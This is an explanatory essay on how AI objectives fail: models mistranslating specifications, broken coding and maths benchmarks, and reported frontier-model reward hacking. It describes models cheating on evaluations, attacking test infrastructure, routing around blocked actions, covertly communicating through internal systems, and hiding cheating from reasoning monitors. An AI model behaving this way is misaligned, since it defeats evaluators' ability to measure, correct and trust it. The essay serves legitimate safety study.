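In Shashank's hardware study, language models translated the written requirements for four chip components into formal properties. All 98 translations were well formed, but only 44 (45%) matched the intended meaning. The others mostly differed in timing, the conditions under which a rule applies, or how they resolved conflicts between requirements. Using the models' translations, a prover certified 56 of 244 violated requirements as satisfied.

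### Comparing independent readings

Shashank's Formal Context Protocol (FCP) is a method for reducing such errors. Two models translate each requirement without seeing the design or each other's work, and software looks for a case that one translation accepts and the other rejects. A person then decides which translation is right. The table shows the hardware study's results for several rules for accepting a requirement without human review.

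| Rule for acceptance | Readings accepted on reference designs (of 104) | Violations certified (of 244) |
|---|---|---|
| The design meets one model's reading | 92 | 56 |
| The design meets both readings | 77 | 10 |
| The readings also agree, given just enough of the other requirements | 64 | 5 |
| The readings also agree, given all the other requirements, and the design meets those too | 31 | 0 |
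| The readings agree without any context | 7 | 0 |

The last two rules eliminated false certificates in the 244 cases but left most requirements for people to review. If the cases were independent random samples, the rule of three would put the rate of false certificates below about 1.2%, but they came from just four designs, so they support a weaker conclusion.

Two models' readings disagreed 45 times, and each time there was a real error. This is almost guaranteed, since two different readings cannot both match the intended one, so the error rate when they agree is more informative. The readings agreed 11 times, and both were wrong in two of those cases. Both times, the models' reading of an ambiguous sentence about taking turns was too literal.

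Shared misreadings also caused the method's only false certificates for code. In one task, a gift card could hold at most $500, and loading $100 or more earned a $5 bonus. The request was unclear about whether to reject a load if only the bonus would push the balance over the limit. Both translators and all three programmers assumed that it should be rejected, contrary to the literal reading that Shashank used as his standard. FCP therefore certified three violations.

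Shashank then added a translator told to choose the reading of the ambiguous phrase that no other translator had chosen. Across the ten programming tasks, this removed the three false certificates but also withheld 12 of the 87 correct ones. He designed this remedy after seeing the failure and tested it on the same tasks, so its performance on new ones is uncertain. The remedy also depends on someone noticing that a phrase is ambiguous.

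### Translating a specification back into English

Another way to check a specification is to have a model explain it in English and compare the explanation with the original request. Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, hides the request from the model that writes the explanation. If that model were shown a request to sort a list, it might explain the specification as if it fully described sorting, even when something is missing. A different model then judges whether the explanation and the request mean the same thing.

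They tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements in four languages. Some statements were faithful and others contained planted errors. About a third of the pairs used harmless rewrites of faithful statements, so a judge could not do well just by detecting edits. The score was the average of the share of faithful statements the judge accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected.

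A single model given both the request and the formal statement scored 80–84%. Adding a list of harmless rewrites and common mistakes raised its score to 83–89%. The two-model method, which withholds the request from the model writing the explanation, scored 88–93%. Giving that model the request reduced the share of faulty statements that the judge rejected by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

Most of the improvement came from accepting more of the faithful statements. For Lean, a language used in formal mathematics, the method rejected 88.4% of the faulty statements, compared with 95.9% for the single model with the list. The method therefore missed almost three times as many faulty statements, even though its overall score was higher. Someone who wants to avoid false assurance might prefer the single model for Lean.

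The benefit also depends on the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stronger judge, scored 91% to 95% on its own. When a Gemini judge with the list also saw the formal statement, the explanation changed its score by less than a point. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on mathematical statements written by models, in which translating back did worse than judging directly. Their own tests used short statements, and in two of the languages most of the planted errors reversed a statement's meaning. Longer specifications with subtler mistakes may be harder to check.

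### Searching for a program that exploits the gap

The easiest way to see a specification's weakness is to find a program that satisfies it but does the wrong thing. In *When Correctness Feedback Erases Evidence*, Agrawal (2026) removed a requirement from the specifications of 12 short programming tasks, then asked four language models to find a program that satisfied the weakened specification but failed the task.

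Each model had three attempts per search. When the attempts were independent and the models received no feedback, 59.0% of searches succeeded. When the models received feedback after each attempt on whether their program compiled, met the specification and passed tests, only 27.1% succeeded. The feedback apparently led them to fix the wrong programs they were supposed to be collecting. In a control that kept the earlier attempt but replaced the feedback with placeholders, 49.3% succeeded, so most of the difference came from the content of the feedback.

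In a follow-up with 16 tasks, Agrawal asked Claude Sonnet 5 to write correct programs from the weakened specifications, without asking it to exploit their weaknesses. Of its 48 programs, 42 met the weakened specification but only 14 met the original. Agrawal also used wrong programs from searches without feedback to repair the specifications. With the repaired specifications, up to 39 of 48 new programs were correct, compared with 44 when the model had the original specification.

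These experiments favoured the searcher. The models knew the specification was incomplete and had examples of mistakes to guide them. Agrawal could also confirm each discovery against the missing requirement, which designers would not have. He found no disadvantage of feedback in his experiments with two other verification languages, so the disadvantage may be specific to this setting.

### True theorems that nobody wanted

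Formal mathematics has the same problem. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof, but it cannot check whether the theorem says what the mathematician meant. A false statement should be impossible to prove, but a true statement may be weaker than the intended theorem, or it may rest on contradictory assumptions, from which anything can be proved.

In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) used AI agents to write about 30,000 lines of Lean on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model trained on a sample performs on new data. Three of the statements they asked the agents to prove were false, and the AI had missed this when it repeatedly reviewed its own work. One false statement used a rectangle to bound the area under a curve in a way that works only if the curve keeps rising or keeps falling.

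The kernel did prevent false theorems here. In all three cases the agent kept leaving the proof unfinished and suggested increasingly drastic rewrites. People discovered the real problem by constructing counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues now recommend rechecking the statement whenever a proof repeatedly fails. Repeated failures would not reveal a statement that is true but too weak, since its proof would succeed.

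In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such faults in five collections of problems that researchers use to compare AI provers. Their software raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections and certified defects for 398 of them, such as statements that were impossible to prove or trivially true. They warn against treating these counts as error rates, because many problems appear in several versions. About half of the certified defects came from one collection that stated its problems as *axioms*, which a prover can cite as established facts.

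Many of the other warnings involved Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and division by zero as 0. A formula that looks right on paper can therefore mean something different in Lean.

Such defects can lower or raise AI provers' scores. Two provers solved none of 20 problems with certified defects, but after researchers corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two. When other researchers repaired statements that had been too weak, provers' success rates fell. An AI system called Aristotle solved a weaker version of a problem than the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the error in the formal statement until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

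Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to look for differences between the informal and formal statements. On 92 selected problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a human reviewer would have to dismiss about three false alarms for every real error.

Some newer systems check the formal statement of a theorem before trying to prove it. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewing agent compares the intended theorem with its formal version and cannot edit either. Other agents begin the proofs only after the reviewer finds no mismatch. The system proved all seven target theorems from two research papers and the many smaller results they needed. This arrangement prevents agents from quietly changing a theorem to make it easier to prove, but its reliability still depends on the reviewer.

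### Whether these checks reduce errors by a known amount

Designers cannot apply a check's measured success rate directly to a new specification, because the reliability of an accepted specification also depends on how often the writer gets specifications right in the first place. Claimcheck's best results were for Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, where it accepted 91.7% of faithful specifications and rejected 94.5% of faulty ones. The table shows what those rates would imply in different settings.

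| Faithful specifications before the check | Faulty specifications among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 1% | 86% |

The check could make errors rare in routine code, but most of the specifications it accepted would still be faulty for a concept that models almost always specify wrongly. A second check with the same rates would reduce the faulty share from 86% to 26% if its mistakes were independent of the first check's, but Shashank's models often made the same mistake.

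Searching for counterexamples has a similar limitation. Agrawal's 59% success rate is for gaps that he created, and nobody knows the rate for gaps that arise naturally. Philipp and *AI4SLT* both report errors that human reviewers caught, but we don't know how many the reviewers missed.

Independent readings, counterexamples and human review therefore reduce errors. Researchers can measure the reduction for errors planted in short specifications, but they do not know how large it is for new tasks, or when an optimiser searches for specifications that pass the checks.

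### Resting AI safety on proofs

Some researchers want to use proofs to establish that powerful AI systems are safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a probability, for instance that the chance of serious harm is below one in a million.

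In principle, a valid proof that a system meets its specification would provide the safety margin that tests cannot, because it covers every plan the system could choose within the formal model, however hard the system searches.

Critics object that nobody knows how to define harm precisely enough. In Shashank's study, models misread most of the requirements for small chip components, whose intended meaning concerned signals and timing. Harm to people also depends on what they value, what would have happened otherwise, and consequences that may take years to appear. Wentworth calls a definition that would stay correct under any amount of optimisation a True Name.

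The world model is just as disputed. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions, so any guarantee about the physical world would at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods. Optimisation could make this worse, because a system that searches for plans it can prove safe may find one that looks safe only because the model leaves something out.

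Dalrymple and colleagues allow for an imperfect world model. The model can include uncertainty, and a proof can require safety under every possibility it covers. During operation, monitors can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch the system to a simpler, safer mode if the two diverge. A narrow task also needs a much smaller specification than human values as a whole would.

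These replies are strongest when a mismatch shows up early and people can recover from it. They are weaker when one action could do irreversible harm before the monitors react, or when the monitors do not measure what went wrong. A more cautious world model also makes it harder to prove that any useful plan is safe.

A proof cannot lower the bound on total risk below the chance that its assumptions are wrong. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of harm is at most one in a million, but there is a 5% chance that the specification or world model misses something serious. We can then conclude only that the overall chance of harm is at most about 5%. Halving the chance of such a mistake would roughly halve that bound, but a stronger verifier would not improve it.

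By late 2026, proving had advanced much further than the other two parts. AI agents could write and verify large amounts of software with little supervision, but they often wrote incorrect specifications even for short programming problems. None of the 2026 studies discussed here attempted a general specification of harm or a world model that included people.

Narrow guarantees already work in software, as Shashank showed with an AI assistant that handles returns for an online shop. The assistant's language model proposes actions, and a short conventional program decides which ones to carry out. The proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, so it covers every proposal the model could make, even if a customer tricks it. The program enforced eight of the nine rules that Shashank could check. It violated the ninth because the shop's instructions required the assistant both to hand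 a customer over to a human at once and to ask first whether they needed anything else.

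## How objectives have held up in frontier AI systems, and whether repairs last

Developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable ones available, seldom prove anything about the objectives they use. They write a plausible grader, watch how systems exploit it, repair it and continue. This could work even if nobody knows the safety margin of any version of the grader, as long as developers repair each flaw before it does serious harm.

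### Patches and the options next to them

Yudkowsky argues against relying on repairs because a ban on one bad option leaves the most similar option that the ban does not cover. He calls this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an AI system with the goal of human happiness, which begins by telling jokes and organising files. When it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin, its programmers notice and subtract 100 points whenever the AI administers heroin. It switches to cocaine and, after they ban the known drugs, to inventing a new one. After further bans, it plans to build a separate machine that gives people the drugs, then to pay people to give them, then to advertise heroin. After the last ban, it goes back to being helpful. Later, it becomes too capable for anyone to edit if it resists, and it finds a way to make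 people's brains produce their own opiates.

The argument requires three conditions. First, the system must search for anything that achieves its goal, so that a close substitute will do. Second, there must be too many options for designers to list. This condition fails in noughts and crosses, where designers who forbid the centre can check the other eight squares and see that none works like it. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of success. Nobody can list all the good moves in chess, but a program with an exact definition of checkmate doesn't need a patch for every bad move.

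An Arbital entry recommends listing what a system may do instead of what it may not, much as a quantilizer stays among familiar actions. A commenter replied that sensible researchers would never build a system that maximises something while avoiding forbidden methods, because such a design is obviously hopeless. The author suspected that the alternatives would also turn out to maximise something once researchers worked out the details.

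Another reply is that a system could learn the general rule behind its patches. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* discusses whether enough examples would let a system infer restrictions very different from those in the examples, such as not imprisoning small children. It also notes that the system might learn to manipulate whoever writes the patches.

### Correcting errors while they are still cheap

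Defenders of repeated repair argue that a reward model only has to score the current language model's answers correctly, not withstand unlimited optimisation. If people regularly rate fresh answers and developers retrain the reward model on those ratings, each round makes a little more optimisation safe. Any flaw the language model has begun to exploit shows up in the answers people see. On this view, a fragile reward model makes training more expensive but not dangerous, and larger models seem to need fewer ratings to learn the same thing. Gao and colleagues' formula also supports frequent retraining.

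Critics reply that the number of corrections could become unmanageable. Suppose a reward model overrates answers that use any combination of 20 stylistic tricks. People need to make 20 corrections if the model learns to discount each trick separately, but about a million if they have to correct each combination. Critics also point out that explicit adversarial training reduces such flaws without eliminating them, as Bukharin and colleagues later found.

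They also worry that a mistake can outlast its correction, because once training has rewarded bad behaviour, later penalties may remove it or may only teach the system to hide it. Developers could avoid this by training a trial version, using ratings of its answers to improve the reward model, and then training again from the earlier version. They would repeat this until people approved of the result, so the version they kept would never have been rewarded for the exploit. The extra training and rating required would be a measure of how much the reward model's fragility matters.

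All of this requires people to recognise bad answers. Wang and colleagues suggest in their survey that graders and systems may adapt to each other over repeated rounds and develop the same blind spots.

### The flaws that testing leaves behind

Suppose an objective has 40 flaws. Ten each affect one option in 100, ten affect one in 10,000, ten affect one in a million, and ten affect one in 100 million. Testers examine 100,000 random options and repair every flaw they find. They repair 21 flaws on average, almost certainly including the 20 most common. The table shows how many of the remaining flaws an optimiser would encounter if it also drew options at random.

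| Options the optimiser searches | Average number of flaws met without repairs | Average number met after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | 21 | 0.9 |
| 10 million | 31 | 10 |

The repairs make a light search almost perfectly safe, so the designers would see excellent results at first. But an optimiser that searches as many options as the testers did has a 60% chance of finding at least one remaining flaw, and one that searches 100 times as many will find about ten.

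A flaw does harm only if the testers miss it and the optimiser finds it. If the testers examine 100 times as many options as the optimiser, the chance of this is at most 0.4% for any one flaw, because the testers will probably find the flaw if it is common and the optimiser will probably miss it if it is rare. The chance can be as high as 25% if both examine the same number of options, and 95% if the optimiser examines 100 times as many as the testers.

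Repeated repair can therefore have a safety margin, the ratio of the testers' search to the optimiser's. This margin shrinks when systems improve faster than the people and tools that test them. The calculation also assumes that every repair works and creates no new flaw.

### Repeated repairs to a coding benchmark

SWE-bench shows how repairs to a grader have worked in practice. The original version, from 2023, drew its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Some of its tests rejected correct work, and some task descriptions were ambiguous. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and in 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

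By early 2026 progress on the new version had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the tests were at fault and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

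In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't mention. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical routine, but the tests also covered two others.

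These faults cause tests to reject correct work. The audit was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong work, because OpenAI selected tasks that its model often failed, and such tests produce passes. The selection also means that 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not cover 362 of the 500. Other researchers have looked for wrong work by re-examining solutions that passed. For example, Yu and colleagues used stronger tests, which rejected about a fifth of these solutions.

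Models had also seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an option called "edit_only" that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included the software version in which that option had appeared.

OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. Reviewers working with AI agents judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag had no deeper review, so the estimate leaves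 out any faults in them.

This audit did look for tests that accept incomplete work. The agent-assisted review identified such tests as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers did so in 9.4%. Both figures look low compared with the results of *SWE-PROOF*, whose auditor overturned most of the passes it examined on the benchmark's Python tasks.

The top score suggests that passing did not always reflect good work. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound by the agent-assisted count, and 482 by the engineers'. So at least 56 passes, or 105 by the engineers' count, were on broken tasks. Incomplete tests were the main fault in only about 30 tasks, or 69 by the engineers' count. The rest of these passes were on tasks with other faults, such as tests that demanded unstated details.

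A model could sometimes guess such details, but it could also look up the answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, cites an analysis by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Cursor's AI auditor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved a known solution in most of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

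As the 2e bound showed, a test that rejects correct work is usually less dangerous than one that accepts wrong work. But in practice the two faults can reinforce each other. If no honest solution can pass a test, the only ways to pass are a lucky guess, a remembered answer or an exploit, and training on that test rewards all three.

### Errors in an answer key

Even mathematics problems with definite answers, which ought to be easier to grade, can contain errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult ones, written and checked by expert mathematicians. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, once knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and conservatively assumed a rate of 10%. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

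The corrected version followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Epoch had allowed for five times as many errors as it knew about, and the review found about four times more than that.

backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting the problems raised models' scores and left their rankings broadly similar. This suggests that the errors had mostly caused right answers to be marked wrong. The flawed version was still fairly good for comparing models, but not for measuring how many problems they could solve.

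The review also supports the case for repeated repair, because AI helped to find errors that experts had missed. OpenAI made the same point about its audit of SWE-bench Pro. As AI systems become better at exploiting a grader, testers can use them to search it more thoroughly for flaws.

### How often frontier models exploit their graders

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests of models on cybersecurity tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In each task, the model had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of text, within set rules. All the models sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the software that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat at a rate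 of 14.1%. The other figures in the table come from Rogero's survey and include results from Transluce, which studied coding sessions with real users, and METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models.

| System | Setting | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | METR's test on early MirrorCode tasks | Attempts in which it tried to cheat | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Cursor's analysis of SWE-bench Pro | Successes that retrieved a known solution | 63% |
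| GPT-5.4 | AISI's cybersecurity tasks | Runs in which it tried to cheat | 14.1% |
| Coding agents | Transluce's study of real sessions | Sessions with severe false claims of success or evasion of checks | Nearly 2% |

These rates are not comparable because they come from different tasks and count different things. They also depend on what the testers noticed. AISI considers its rates lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

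Results conflict on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses tests that contradict the written task, so a model can pass only by cheating. According to Rogero, more capable models cheated more on this benchmark too, except among Claude models. *SpecBench* (2026) found less reward hacking in more capable models, and AISI found no clear trend. AISI suggests that training methods matter as well as capability. If so, developers may be able to lower the rate of cheating. But even if more capable models cheat no more often, their exploits may do more damage and be harder to detect.

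Instructing a model not to cheat is a weak remedy. In a 2025 METR experiment that Rogero cites, a model cheated in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended raised the rate to 95%.

Models may also cheat more seriously when they have no honest way to succeed. AISI once accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, setting off a security alert. After OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems during an evaluation in July 2026, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

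### One model with three scores

Cheating can leave evaluators unable to tell how capable a model is. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

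| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success treats skill at finding bugs in the test as skill at the task. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a long time horizon. METR does not consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

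METR still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. Because the independent measurement had failed, the safety judgement depended partly on the developer's results. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

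### What happens after developers block an exploit

Some repairs to frontier systems have failed much as Yudkowsky's argument predicts. When developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands. At OpenAI, models in training exploited an internal software system to pass messages, and later gained administrator control of it. Rogero reports that OpenAI removed their access, repaired the flaws they had used and continued training. Within days, the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

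Repairs to a model's behaviour can also be incomplete. Anthropic found that a model which had learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. *Inoculation prompting* worked better. In this method, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, so that exploiting it doesn't teach the model to disobey instructions. The method has known gaps, and its developers recommend combining it with others.

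Developers can look for exploits in the reasoning that many models write before they act. If they also penalise suspicious reasoning in training, a model may learn to keep cheating but hide it. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, even when they had not been trained this way. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

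A fall in detected cheating is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of runs and its developers detect 80% of those cases, so they see cheating in 16% of runs. If they see cheating in only 4% of their next model's runs, that model may cheat in 5% of runs, with 80% of cases still detected. It may also still cheat in 20% of runs, with only 20% of cases detected.

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was obvious and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR would be more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether they had would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

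### Automating the repairs

AI systems may be able to speed up repairs. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, described an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and some other failures in language models with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the idea on ten failures, including deception and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the agents built on one another's results for up to 48 hours.

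The agents tried to improve the model on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so strong results on some benchmarks can't easily make up for a weak result on another. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%.

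For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. Selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced almost every failure in simulated conversations, which the researchers had not used to choose between methods. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so a varied set of proxies held up better under optimisation than a single one.

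Anthropic, where part of the team worked, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison is biased towards the agents because the people had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the best score inflates the agents' figure. If 150 methods were equally good and random error in their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would appear about 8 points better than it was.

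A monitor also detected agents trying to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, some built training data that imitated the benchmark, and others hid a step that broke the rules. The monitors that reviewed their code were based on the same model as the agents, so they may have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

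Chen and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored close to the released model on the same ten failures. They caution that this doesn't show the model was aligned overall. Anthropic's blog version has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well enough to measure.

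*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on problems where people cannot easily check the results could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly confident that their next system was aligned, and they would have no reason to start another round of repairs.
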